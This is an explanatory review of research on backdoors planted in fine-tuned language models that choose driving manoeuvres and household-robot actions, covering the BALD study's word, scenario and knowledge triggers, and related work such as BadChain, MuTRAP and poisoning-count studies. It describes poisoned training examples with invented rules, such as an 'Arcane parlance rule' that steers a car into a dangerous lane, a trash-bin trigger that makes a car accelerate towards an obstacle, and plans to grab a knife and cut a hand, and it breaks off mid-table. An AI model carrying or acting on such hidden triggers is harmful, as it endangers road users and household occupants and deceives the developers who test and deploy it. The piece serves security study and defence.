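# Word, scenario and knowledge triggers: backdoors in fine-tuned language models that choose driving and robot actions

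## How does a language model choose a manoeuvre, and where can a backdoor enter?

A large language model (LLM), the kind of neural network behind chatbots, takes in text and produces a likely continuation. When the text describes a road or a kitchen, the continuation can name a manoeuvre or a series of robot actions, so the model can serve as the decision module of a vehicle or robot. Developers seldom use a general model unchanged for this. They train it further on examples from the task, or they start from a model that somebody else has trained further and put online.

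That habit makes a backdoor possible, which is behaviour trained into a model that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears. A backdoored driving model slows down for an obstacle as it should, but may accelerate when the trigger is present. *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?* (Jiao, Xie and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, is the main study of such backdoors in decision modules. It introduces a framework called BALD (backdoor attacks against LLM-based decision-making) and compares three triggers. The word trigger (BALD-word) is a rare phrase in the instruction. The scenario trigger (BALD-scene) is a kind of scene, described in ordinary words. The knowledge trigger (BALD-RAG) is a phrase hidden in an otherwise correct entry of a knowledge store that the model consults.

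### One decision, from sensors to steering

In the simplest of the BALD tests, a car drives along a two-lane highway in a simulator. A short program called the scenario descriptor uses the exact position and speed of every vehicle in the simulation to calculate the time to collision in each lane, which is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if both kept their speed. It then fills in a template, which states that the car is in the right lane and that the time to collision is 4.8 seconds in the left lane and 7.7 seconds in the right. A real car has to estimate positions and speeds from cameras and other sensors, and an image-reading model can write the description instead of a template.

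The description goes into a prompt, the full text the model receives. The prompt starts with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions. Here they tell the model that it is driving on a two-lane highway and should pick the lane with the longer time to collision. One or more worked examples follow. A model can copy the pattern of such examples without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. The current scene and the question come last.

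The model then writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. It lists the lanes open to the car, compares 7.7 with 4.8, concludes that the right lane is safer, and ends with a line in a fixed format that names the lane. Software reads only that final line, and an ordinary controller carries out the choice. The process then repeats with the new scene. The intermediate steps also matter to an attacker, because a model that has learned false reasoning will follow it to a wrong action.

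A household robot follows the same loop, but the model's answers are longer. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security threats, divides the process into a planning module that breaks a command such as "clean the kitchen" into steps, a translation module that turns the steps into machine instructions, the hardware that executes them, and a feedback loop that reports the outcome to the planner. In the BALD household test, planning and translation nearly merge because the model itself writes a short program of commands like walk, grab and put.

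Developers can adapt a general model to such a task by changing its weights or by changing its input. Fine-tuning changes the weights: the model trains further on example prompts with the right answers. Doing this to every weight is expensive. Dong, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Philosopher's Stone*, put the cost for a model with seven billion parameters at eight high-end Nvidia processors and hundreds of dollars. Many developers therefore train a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. Take one weight matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns. LoRA freezes $W$ and adds a correction

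$$\Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,A^{\top}B,$$

where $A$ has $r$ rows and $m$ columns, $B$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns, and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. Training adjusts only $A$ and $B$, and the rank $r$ is far smaller than $m$ or $n$. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 8, that means 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. The result is a small file that a developer can share, download and attach to the original model.

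Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) changes the input instead. A retriever searches stored text for the entry most similar to the current situation and adds it to the prompt. Jiao and colleagues' retriever turns each text into a vector and picks the entry whose vector is closest in direction to that of the current scene. The stored text can describe past driving experience or contain rules that engineers wrote.

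### Where such planners are in use

For cars, planners that work from a text description are now mostly a research tool. The highway planner in *LA-RL* (2025) receives positions and speeds as text and chooses whether to change left, keep its lane or change right. Qu, Chen and Labi (2026), in *Jev with Foresight*, ran their text-based planner in the same highway simulator as BALD. Their main practical complaint is that writing out a chain of thought is slow and resource-intensive when the car needs a decision every fraction of a second. Much of the field has moved to models that take in camera images directly. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) survey dozens of these in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*; some still output a verbal command such as "change lane", while others output a path or control values. Industry has moved the same way. XPENG, a Chinese carmaker, removed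 the "language translation" step from its VLA 2.0 model, which goes from visual signals to action commands, and Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026) reported the full rollout in September. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) lists Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of networks that turn raw sensor data into steering commands. Waymo has kept a language component that doesn't depend on text alone. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an encoder for camera, lidar and radar data that handles quick reactions, alongside a vision-language model for harder reasoning, and Waymo (2026) described the same division in August. The BALD driving results are therefore evidence about a research design and, by extension, about the language component of larger systems, not measurements on any car now on sale.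 The household test is closer to current practice, since Huang and colleagues still treat a language planner as the core of the robots they survey.

### Who the attacker is

In *Safety in Embodied AI*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) find published backdoor attacks on the perception, planning and action layers of such systems. All three BALD triggers act on the planner.

Jiao and colleagues assume an attacker who fine-tunes a general model for driving or robotics, builds in a backdoor and publishes the result on a public model-sharing site such as Hugging Face. The model must beat general models at the task and roughly match one fine-tuned without a backdoor, because developers choose models by those scores. A developer then downloads it, tests it on inputs without the trigger, sees nothing wrong and installs it.

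Dong and colleagues make much the same assumption about LoRA adapters. Their attacker has only consumer-grade graphics cards, which can train an adapter but not a whole model, and can promote the adapter on social media to get downloads. The attack is cheap and works in experiments. After disclosing their findings to Hugging Face, Dong and colleagues went through the projects reported on a vulnerability platform and found no report of a trojaned adapter.

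The publishing step fits some of the BALD models better than others. LLaMA2 has open weights, so an attacker can alter the model and upload it. An attacker who fine-tunes GPT-3.5 or PaLM2 through the provider's interface never receives the weights, and so could sell or share access to the model but could not post it for download.

A weaker attacker can only slip bad examples into a developer's dataset, and the developer then unknowingly trains the model on them. This attacker must keep the bad examples few enough to escape notice, and can't control the training settings or test the finished model and start again if the trigger misfires. The BALD attacker can control the settings, test the model and retrain it. Jiao and colleagues also set no fixed limit on the share of poisoned examples, provided that clean performance holds up and the backdoor does not go off by accident. They introduce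 the weaker attacker in an appendix, as the premise for testing one defence. Their headline success rates are for the stronger attacker, so they can't be assumed to apply unchanged when an attacker can only contaminate a dataset.

Security researchers often classify attackers by what they know. Huang and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who knows everything about the system, including the weights, a grey-box attacker as one who knows parts of it, and a black-box attacker as one who can only interact with it from outside. The BALD attacker fits more than one of these categories because it completely controls the model's weights before release but can only send queries to the retriever afterwards.

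### What the attacker wants, in formulas

Jiao and colleagues write the attacker's aims as three quantities to minimise. In these, $M_{\theta'}$ is the backdoored model, $M_{\theta_0}$ is a clean one, $d$ is the worked examples in the prompt, $q$ is the query about the current scene and $t$ is the trigger. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far one answer is from another, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over situations.

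The attack has to work. When the trigger is present, the backdoored model should give the response $r_{\text{attack}}$ that the attacker chose in advance:

$$\min_{\theta',\,t}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(M_{\theta'}(d,q,t),\;r_{\text{attack}}\big)\big]$$

The matching metric is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's decision.

Clean behaviour has to survive. When the trigger is absent, the backdoored model should answer as a clean model would:

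$$\min_{\theta',\,t}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(M_{\theta'}(d,q),\;M_{\theta_0}(d,q)\big)\big]$$

Clean accuracy, the share of untriggered inputs on which the model decides correctly, measures most of this, but it can miss a backdoor that also fires on scenes similar to the trigger scene. For example, if the trigger scene is a grey trash bin in the road, a model that also accelerates towards blue bins could still score well on a test set with no bins. Jiao and colleagues therefore add boundary scenarios, which differ from the trigger scene in only a feature or two, and measure the false alarm rate, the share of these scenarios in which the backdoor still fires.

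Finally, a clean model has to ignore the trigger:

$$\min_{t}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(M_{\theta_0}(d,q,t),\;M_{\theta_0}(d,q)\big)\big]$$

Here the attacker can vary only the trigger, since the clean model belongs to somebody else. The attacker wants to keep the trigger hidden, and a phrase that caused errors in every model would draw attention. The benign distinguishability rate measures the change in a clean model's accuracy when the trigger phrase is added to its input. Ideally, it is close to zero. Jiao and colleagues define it only for trigger phrases. It has no counterpart for a scenario trigger, which puts no odd words into the prompt.

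For household tasks, two measures replace clean accuracy: a success rate, which counts finished tasks, and a partial success rate, which gives credit for incomplete ones.

### What the tests consist of

Jiao and colleagues ran their attacks in three settings.

| Setting | What the model chooses | What the attacker wants | Size of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighwayEnv, a highway simulator | Left or right lane | The wrong lane | Probably about 124 cases |
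| nuScenes and CARLA, street scenes as text | Change lane left or right, keep lane and speed, accelerate, decelerate | Acceleration towards an obstacle | 50 scenes; 31 for the knowledge trigger |
| VirtualHome, a simulated home | A program of household actions | A knife on the bed | 10 tasks; 19 for the scenario trigger's clean test |

The figure for HighwayEnv is inferred from the published percentages for that test, most of which are whole multiples of 1/124. nuScenes is a collection of recordings from real streets. The researchers used CARLA, a driving simulator, for scenes that such recordings rarely contain, like a trash bin in the middle of the lane. VirtualHome needed a separate set of 19 tasks because its trigger scene is the kitchen, and six of the ten standard tasks take the robot there.

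The driving tests cover OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Meta's seven-billion-parameter LLaMA2 and Google's PaLM2. The household results are for GPT-3.5 only. All three were already old when the paper came out, and much stronger models have since replaced them.

These test sets are small. With 50 scenes, each scene counts for two percentage points, and a score of 72% has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 58% to 83%. Differences of a few points between two models on nuScenes are therefore not meaningful. The source of the test scenes is also a weakness. Jiao and colleagues took the triggered and boundary versions from the same block of nuScenes scenes as their clean training data, so the backdoored models had probably already been trained on much of the surrounding description.

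The nuScenes labels also need caution because GPT-4 wrote them. It was given the first few frames of each scene, a speed and a navigation instruction, and it wrote both the description and the "correct" decision. To check the decisions, the researchers had three people make their own for a sample of ten of the 50 evaluation scenes. GPT-4 agreed with the majority about 90% of the time, but with only ten scenes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. Because the labels are GPT-4's decisions, "accuracy" on nuScenes measures agreement with GPT-4. GPT-4 also produced the clean training examples, so fine-tuning on them will raise accuracy whether or not the driving gets better.

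### Why developers fine-tune at all

The threat model depends on developers wanting a fine-tuned model, because nobody would download the attacker's model if a general one were good enough. Jiao and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning helps by comparing clean models before and after benign fine-tuning, with and without retrieval. The figures are clean accuracy in per cent.

| Model | HighwayEnv, before | HighwayEnv, after | nuScenes, before | nuScenes, after |
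|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 68.8 | 100.0 | 48.0 | 72.0 |
| LLaMA2 | 41.9 | 100.0 | 50.0 | 70.0 |
| PaLM2 | 61.3 | 99.2 | 66.0 | 74.0 |
| GPT-3.5 with RAG | 77.4 | 100.0 | 60.0 | 66.0 |
| LLaMA2 with RAG | 55.3 | 96.8 | 2.0 | 74.0 |
| PaLM2 with RAG | 87.1 | 99.2 | 66.0 | 84.0 |

Fine-tuning brings a large gain for every model on HighwayEnv. On nuScenes, the gain ranges from three scenes out of 50 (GPT-3.5 with RAG) to 36 (LLaMA2 with RAG). The LLaMA2 gain is weak evidence of better driving, because the untuned model could not handle the longer prompt and failed to answer in the required format, a problem that fine-tuning fixed.

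The household results are much less persuasive. Over three runs, GPT-3.5 finished 37% of the tasks before fine-tuning and 40% after, with a spread of 17 points in the result after fine-tuning. The partial success rate rose from 66% to 70%. Jiao and colleagues say these results are in line with the driving results, but they do not show that fine-tuning helped the robot.

The argument may also be out of date. The HighwayEnv task requires comparing two numbers under a rule stated in the prompt, and a current model should manage that without extra training. The stronger reason to fine-tune now is probably that small specialised models are faster and cheaper. In an example from November 2026, Qu and colleagues attached a LoRA adapter to an open model with only half a billion parameters to predict how nearby traffic would move. They trained the adapter themselves, but a developer with less time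 or data might well look for a finished one online.

### What access each trigger needs

All three triggers work only if the developer has installed the attacker's model. They differ in what the attacker must do once the car or robot is running. The middle column below uses Jiao and colleagues' classification, which defines "internal system intrusion" as gaining access to the system's internals at run time, for instance to change the prompt.

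| Trigger | Where it enters | Internal intrusion at run time? | What the attacker has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | The query in the prompt | Yes | Insert the phrase while the system runs |
| Scenario | The physical surroundings | No | Arrange the scene, or wait for it to occur |
| Knowledge | The knowledge store | No | Add entries to the store beforehand; a matching scene must then occur |

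The word trigger requires the most access, because the attacker must be able to rewrite the car's prompts in real time. An attacker who can do that has already broken into the car and might be able to do harm without a backdoor. The scenario trigger only requires someone to put a trash bin on the road.

The "no" for the knowledge trigger is correct only under that narrow definition. The attacker does not have to tamper with anything when the model makes its decision, but must have been able to write to the knowledge store earlier, and the store is part of the deployed system. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge this by assuming "limited access to the knowledge database". How hard it is to get that access depends on who can add entries. If the store accepts driving experience from many vehicles or outside contributors, an attacker might add an entry by ordinary means. If only the developer's engineers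 can edit it, the attacker would need a break-in or an insider, so the knowledge trigger would require an intrusion just as the word trigger does, only earlier.

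## How does a rare phrase take over a decision?

BALD-word makes a model choose the attacker's action whenever a particular phrase appears in its instruction. It is the simplest of the three attacks. It matters even if few attackers will ever be able to edit a car's prompts, because the knowledge trigger reuses it. The attacker chooses a phrase by trying candidates in prompts, then fine-tunes the model until the phrase reliably leads to the wrong decision.

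### Choosing the phrase

A good trigger phrase almost never appears in ordinary input, and a clean model ignores it. Jiao and colleagues ask a language model for a rare phrase that has little connection to the subject and should not change the answer when added to a question. They then test the phrase in prompts that contain a few worked examples and adjust it if necessary. No weights change at this stage, so each trial takes only a few queries.

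The method comes from an earlier attack, *BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which poisons only the worked examples in a prompt and leaves the model unchanged. *BadChain* illustrates the request for a rare phrase with the answer "In arcane parlance", and Jiao and colleagues use the same phrase in BALD.

Their reason for testing phrases in prompts is that learning from examples in a prompt approximates fine-tuning. For this they cite theoretical work by Dai and colleagues and by Irie and colleagues. The idea is easiest to see in a single linear layer with starting weights $W_0$. Gradient descent on training inputs $x_i$ adds a term $e_i x_i^{\top}$ for each one, where $e_i$ is the error signal scaled by the learning rate. For a new input $x$, the trained layer then outputs

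$$\Big(W_0+\sum_i e_i x_i^{\top}\Big)x \;=\; W_0x+\sum_i e_i\,(x_i^{\top}x).$$

The last sum multiplies each stored $e_i$ by the similarity between $x_i$ and $x$. An attention layer, the part of an LLM that draws on earlier text, computes the same kind of weighted sum over the examples in the prompt. Those examples can therefore act like a small, temporary change to the model's weights.

This equality reasonably supports an analogy between prompting and fine-tuning, but it is weak evidence for predicting the results of one from the other. It holds only for attention without the normalising step (softmax) that standard LLMs use, and the vectors stored for prompt examples need not match the error signals that training would produce. In experiments by Xiang and colleagues, prompt examples that paired a trigger with a changed answer but gave no false reasoning succeeded at most 18.3% of the time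 on any combination of four models and six tasks. Gradient training on pairs that also lack false reasoning works almost every time, as Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) found in *MuTRAP*, an attack on household-robot planners. So a phrase that fails in a prompt might still work well after fine-tuning.

BALD probably doesn't need the approximation to be good, because the prompt trials mainly have to confirm that the phrase doesn't affect clean models, which anyone can check directly. Jiao and colleagues credit their success rates partly to their trigger design, but they report no comparison with an arbitrary rare phrase, so this first stage may have added little.

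### Training in a false argument

In the second stage, the attacker keeps the phrase fixed and fine-tunes the model on a mix of poisoned examples and ordinary driving examples. Each poisoned example pairs a question that contains the phrase with a chain of reasoning that cites the phrase and ends in the wrong action.

In the published lane example, the car is in the left lane, where the time to collision is 1.2 seconds, compared with 4.2 seconds in the right lane. A clean model follows its standing instruction to choose the lane with the longer time and moves right. The attacker then inserts "in Arcane parlance" just after the words about choosing the left lane.

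The first step of the response still correctly states that both lanes are open to the car. In the second step, the model cites an "Arcane parlance rule", under which the left lane has the longer time to collision and is always the safe choice. It picks the left lane in the third step and names it in the final line, so the car stays where it would hit something in 1.2 seconds at current speeds. Both numbers in the prompt are correct, but the prompt doesn't define an Arcane parlance rule, which the model learned only from the poisoned training data.

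The false argument is useful to the attacker because an LLM writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it. Write $q$ for the query, $t$ for the trigger, $r$ for a possible chain of reasoning and $a$ for the action. Then

$$P(a\mid q,t)=\sum_r P(r\mid q,t)\,P(a\mid r,q,t).$$

If the reasoning $r$ concludes that the left lane is safe, a competent model will nearly always choose the left lane, so the second factor is already close to one. Fine-tuning mostly has to make the false $r$ likely when the trigger $t$ is present. The model can still follow its instruction to choose the safer lane, because its reasoning now identifies the wrong lane as safer.

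It is less clear exactly what the model learns. In the example, the phrase appears beside the left lane, which is also the dangerous one. The model could have learned to choose whichever lane the phrase accompanies, or whichever lane has the shorter time. An attacker could use the first rule to steer the car, while the second would always put it in danger. The published success rate doesn't show which rule the model learned.

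In the household test, the phrase goes at the end of the task name, for example after a request to throw away a lime. The model then writes a program that starts with a comment about an "Arcane-parlance plan", fetches a knife and puts it on the bed.

### How often it works

The attack succeeded 100% of the time against GPT-3.5, LLaMA2 and PaLM2 on both HighwayEnv and nuScenes. It also succeeded 100% of the time against GPT-3.5 in VirtualHome, where Jiao and colleagues counted a run as a success if it ended with a knife on the bed, whatever else the robot had done.

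The test sets are small, so even a perfect score leaves the true success rate uncertain. If the attack succeeds in all 124 highway cases, its true success rate could still be as low as 97% (at 95% confidence). The lower limit is about 93% for 50 street scenes and about 69% for ten household tasks. Even at these lower limits, the attack would work most of the time in all three settings.

The backdoor also reduces ordinary performance very little. The largest drop compared with benign fine-tuning was 2.4 percentage points, or about three cases, for PaLM2 on HighwayEnv. On nuScenes, the backdoored GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2 scored slightly higher than the clean versions, by one or two scenes. The backdoored household planner finished 47% of its normal tasks, compared with 40% for the clean one, a difference well within random variation.

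### How much poisoned data it takes

For the nuScenes result, Jiao and colleagues used 50 scenes as clean training data and another 50 as poisoned data. In a separate test, they tried smaller poisoned shares of 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10%. At 7.5%, the attack's success rate was close to 100% on both GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2.

Without the number of examples, the 7.5% share is hard to apply to other datasets. It would be about four examples if the test used the 50 clean nuScenes scenes, and 750 in a dataset of 10,000. An attacker who can only slip examples into somebody else's dataset needs to know whether the share or the number determines if the attack works.

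Most of the later evidence suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted a trigger that made them produce gibberish. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but about 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data.

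They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to BALD's setup. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack's success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model saw, and hardly at all on the amount of clean data. GPT-3.5, one of the models used in BALD, behaved the same way when they fine-tuned it through OpenAI's interface.

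The number of poisoned examples needed varies widely. In *AutoBackdoor* (2025), which tests five ways of planting a backdoor that slants a model's recommendations, ten poisoned examples gave success rates of 52% to 61% on Llama-3.1-8B, and 200 gave 95% to 99%. The poisoned share of the data also rose, from 1% to 20%, so this test can't separate the effects of number and share. A more complicated behaviour took many more examples in *SilentCall*, where Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a software agent to leak the user's credentials once the system date reached a chosen year. Over 161 training runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where those made up almost half of the data. It became common from about 1,000. Near that boundary, the outcome depended on chance. Four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost the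 same training loss, but their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

A few hundred poisoned examples are not always enough. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested a four-billion-parameter model with 50,000 poisoned documents in its pretraining data, or 0.01% of the total. After further training as an agent, the backdoor fired on only about 1% of triggered prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. When the poisoned share was 0.1%, it fired on 20% to 24%. The result rests on one training run per setting, and pretraining is very different from the final fine-tuning step that BALD attacks. But it suggests that the constant number of poisoned examples reported by Souly and colleagues is specific to the simple behaviours they tested.

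Clean examples also contribute to the attack by helping to keep the backdoor tied to its trigger. Among the SilentCall models in which a backdoor took hold, 36 were trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, and 31 of those fired on no more than 2% of untriggered prompts. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 models stayed within that limit.

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German, had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael, and trained a second copy of the model on those lists. The copy never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary number lists for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. With the total held at 30,000 lists, the effect was strongest when 30% of the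 lists came from the model told to answer in German, and it disappeared when all of them did.

A simple regression model shows how a rare phrase can take over a decision. Suppose the odd behaviour gets a score of $w_{\text{task}}+w_{\text{trigger}}$ when both the task and the trigger are present. Poisoned examples always contain both, so they determine only the sum, and training on them alone tends to put the weight on the task. Clean examples contain the task without the trigger and show normal behaviour, so adding them pushes $w_{\text{task}}$ towards zero, and $w_{\text{trigger}}$ then has to make up the whole score.

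Clarke and colleagues studied broad habits that carry over to unrelated questions, so their percentages don't transfer to lane choices. BALD's training mix also contains clean driving examples from the start. Still, these results give developers little reason to expect that a large clean dataset will dilute a few bad examples. The 7.5% share was enough in one small experiment, but a far smaller share might be enough in a much larger dataset.

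### Poisoning only the prompt

BadChain needs no training. The attacker takes some of the worked examples in a prompt, adds the trigger to each question, inserts an extra reasoning step, and changes the answer. In arithmetic problems, for instance, the extra step multiplies the correct result by 2.1. When the trigger appears in a real question, the model adds the same kind of step and changes its answer.

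On six standard reasoning tasks, Xiang and colleagues report average attack success rates of 85.1% for GPT-3.5, 76.6% for Llama2, 87.1% for PaLM2 and 97.0% for GPT-4. The attack works because of the extra step. When they asked GPT-4 what the phrase meant, it usually described a special operation on the result if the examples contained the step, but it found no significant role for the phrase if they did not.

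Jiao and colleagues ran BadChain on models that had been through benign fine-tuning for driving, and it did far worse. All figures are percentages.

| Test and model | BadChain: attack success | BadChain: clean accuracy | BALD-word: attack success | BALD-word: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighwayEnv, GPT-3.5 | 12.9 | 96.8 | 100 | 99.2 |
| HighwayEnv, LLaMA2 | 48.4 | 79.0 | 100 | 100 |
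| HighwayEnv, PaLM2 | 5.6 | 83.9 | 100 | 96.8 |
| nuScenes, GPT-3.5 | 22 | 72 | 100 | 74 |
| nuScenes, LLaMA2 | 26 | 64 | 100 | 74 |
| nuScenes, PaLM2 | 10 | 74 | 100 | 72 |

Jiao and colleagues infer from the low BadChain rates that fine-tuning makes a model much more robust against poisoned prompts. The comparison can't establish this because both the model and the task changed. The high rates come from general models on arithmetic and similar tasks, and the low ones from fine-tuned models on driving. Testing the inference would require running BadChain on the general models with the same driving prompts, which nobody did. Jiao and colleagues partly acknowledge the problem when they name the difficulty of the tasks as a cause alongside fine-tuning. Their inference is still plausible, since a model trained on many examples of one task may rely less on the few in its prompt.

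The clean accuracy figures also count against the inference, because a model that had learned to ignore the examples in its prompt wouldn't lose so much accuracy. With benign fine-tuning and a normal prompt, LLaMA2 chose the right lane every time on HighwayEnv. With BadChain's poisoned examples in the prompt, its accuracy without the trigger fell to 79%, and PaLM2's fell from 99.2% to 83.9%. In VirtualHome, GPT-3.5 finished 17% of its ordinary tasks instead of 40%, while the attack succeeded 20% of the time. The poisoned examples seem instead to have disrupted these models' decisions without giving the attacker much control over them.

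Some of the recorded attack successes may be ordinary mistakes. HighwayEnv offers only two lanes, so if every wrong lane counts as a success, an ordinary mistake can't be distinguished from a successful attack. On that reading, PaLM2 erred more often without the trigger (16.1%) than with it (5.6%), and the attack had no visible effect. For LLaMA2, an ordinary error rate of 21% could account for a good part of the recorded 48.4% success rate.

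Poor tuning is another possible explanation. BadChain is sensitive to details. On one set of arithmetic problems, its success rate against GPT-4 fell from 97% to 6% when the trigger moved from the end of the question to the middle. A version adjusted to the driving prompts might do better.

Even if my reading of the table is right, it would change little for a developer, because this kind of protection depends on who did the fine-tuning. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model to resist poisoned prompts may be installing one that was backdoored with BALD-word.

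### A frozen model and several trigger words

BALD-word changes the model's weights or attaches an adapter to them. MuTRAP, by Al Nahian and colleagues, accepted by the robotics conference IROS for 2026, instead puts the backdoor in a soft prompt, a short series of learned vectors that goes in front of every request and corresponds to no particular words. It assumes a common arrangement in robotics, where one general model on a central server serves many robots and each robot adapts it with a soft prompt. The attacker trains the soft prompt, or supplies the data for it, without modifying the model on the server.

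Let $F$ be the frozen model, $P$ the soft prompt, $x$ the task, $y$ the correct plan, $\tau$ a trigger and $y_{\text{bad}}$ the harmful plan. With $\oplus$ for joining two inputs end to end, the attacker adjusts only $P$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(F(P\oplus x),\,y)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(F(P\oplus x\oplus\tau),\,y_{\text{bad}})\big].$$

The first term preserves normal plans, and the second trains in the attack. Unlike BALD-word, MuTRAP uses no false reasoning, so the trigger leads directly to the harmful plan. An inspection of the model on the server would find nothing wrong because the attack does not change that model.

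The other novelty is that the attacker can plant many triggers at once. Al Nahian and colleagues build each trigger from two tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of asking a model for a rare phrase. For each of the two positions, they learn a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Gradient descent can't directly handle the all-or-nothing choice of a token, so they use a smooth approximation, and training shifts the probabilities towards tokens that bring out the harmful plan. They then draw as many triggers as they want from the learned probabilities, including the made-up word "herical".

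In the main test, each model had two triggers, and both led to a plan to find a knife, grab it and cut a hand. The figures are percentages.

| Frozen model | Clean accuracy | Attack success, trigger 1 | Attack success, trigger 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-J-6B | 100.0 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
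| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 99.8 | 97.3 | 98.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 99.4 | 98.8 | 97.6 |

Both measures mean something slightly different here than in BALD. Attack success gives partial credit, so a plan that finds and grabs the knife but doesn't cut anyone scores two thirds. The partial credit makes little difference because the average is so high. Every incomplete plan loses at least a third of a point, so even the lowest score, 97.3%, implies that at least 92% of the plans contained all three steps.

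Clean accuracy is the more misleading label because it counts plans without harmful steps, so a useless plan passes as long as it is harmless. A simulator test of five of the models on six household tasks is better evidence of plan quality. Average success was slightly higher after the attack for all five models; for Llama-2-7B it went from 68.8% to 70.7%. But that model's success on individual tasks changed much more, falling from 96.9% to 61.5% on working at a computer and rising from 4.7% to 50.8% on watching television. A developer who cared about one particular task might well notice a difference but would have no reason to suspect an attack.

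Learned triggers worked more reliably than other triggers when a model had many of them. With ten triggers in GPT2-Large, the worst learned trigger worked 97.5% of the time, against 86.7% for the worst of ten that the researchers took from earlier papers or picked at random. With 20 triggers, the figures were 98.1% and 84.7%. The learned triggers also fired by accident much less often. Different triggers in the same model can lead to different harms. In a model with one trigger for cutting a hand and another for putting a cat on a lit stove, both worked 99.1% of the time.

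These seven models are small by current standards, but some are newer than those in BALD, and two were trained on the outputs of a reasoning model. Al Nahian and colleagues attribute the slightly lower scores of those two to their reasoning ability. A gap of one or two points is weak evidence for that, and would mean little protection even if they are right.

The word trigger is easier to deliver to the household robot in MuTRAP than to a car, because the robot takes requests in ordinary language. An attacker may only need to ask it to serve an apple and add "herical", without breaking in. Somebody still has to get the odd word into the request, so a robot that listens only to its owner would be much harder to trigger.

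## How can an ordinary scene act as the trigger?

An attacker using a scenario trigger (BALD-scene) does not have to insert an odd phrase into the prompt, because the victim's own equipment adds the trigger. The attacker leaves a grey trash bin in the lane, the car's camera records it, and the scenario descriptor includes it in the text for the decision module. The backdoored model then accelerates, even though nobody has tampered with the prompt or the software since the developer installed the model.

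The attacker can also wait for the scene to occur. A grey bin in the middle of a lane is rare, so an attacker who wanted a crash at a particular place and time would have to put one there. Other scenes occur every day. Jiao and colleagues mention a pedestrian ahead as a possible trigger, and the backdoor in their household robot activates when the robot's plan includes the kitchen. An attacker who uses such a common trigger gives up control over when the harm happens and to whom.

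The BALD paper describes its scene-triggered attack, BALD-scene, as alignment in reverse. Developers train chat models to recognise a kind of harmful request, however the user words it, and to refuse. BALD-scene uses similar training to make a model recognise a kind of scene and respond dangerously.

### Making the training scenes

The attacker needs many versions of the same scene, since a model trained on only one description might memorise its wording. Jiao and colleagues define the scene once in Scenic, a programming language for traffic scenes, and generate many variations from that definition. The CARLA simulator renders each one, and a camera on the simulated car records the images.

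GPT-4 then writes a description, some reasoning and a decision, as it did for the nuScenes scenes. Without the random speed and navigation instruction in each example, it tended to choose cautious actions, which made the examples too alike.

At this point the examples are harmless, because the car should slow down for the bin. A language model then rewrites them, changing the decision for a target scene to acceleration and adjusting the reasoning to fit. Jiao and colleagues avoid openly malicious reasoning because training on harmful text can weaken a model's overall safety, and a model that misbehaved everywhere would reveal the backdoor.

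The rewriter also produces boundary scenarios, in which it changes the bin's colour or replaces the bin with another object, such as a mailbox or a football, but keeps the safe decision. *Exploring Backdoor Attacks against Large Language Model-based Decision Making* (Jiao, Xie and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same study, gives defaults of 42 target scenarios and 21 boundary scenarios.

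Those numbers are small, but they are probably a large share of the training data. If the attacker mixed them with the 50 clean nuScenes scenes, the target scenes would make up 37% of the total, whereas 7.5% was enough for the word trigger. Jiao and colleagues tried low poisoned shares only with the word trigger, so the weaker attacker, who can only contaminate a dataset, may not be able to plant a scenario trigger.

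### An invented law

Adding boundary scenes on their own made the model largely ignore the grey bin too, so Jiao and colleagues combined them with what they call contrastive reasoning. The model learns to describe the obstacle first and then to state whether the scene satisfies a made-up "law of gray-trash-bin-in-front". Only after that does it reason about what to do. Their published pair of training examples differs only in the colour of the bin:

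| | Grey bin | Blue bin |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Wet street, 6 mph, bin in the car's path, instruction to go straight on | The same |
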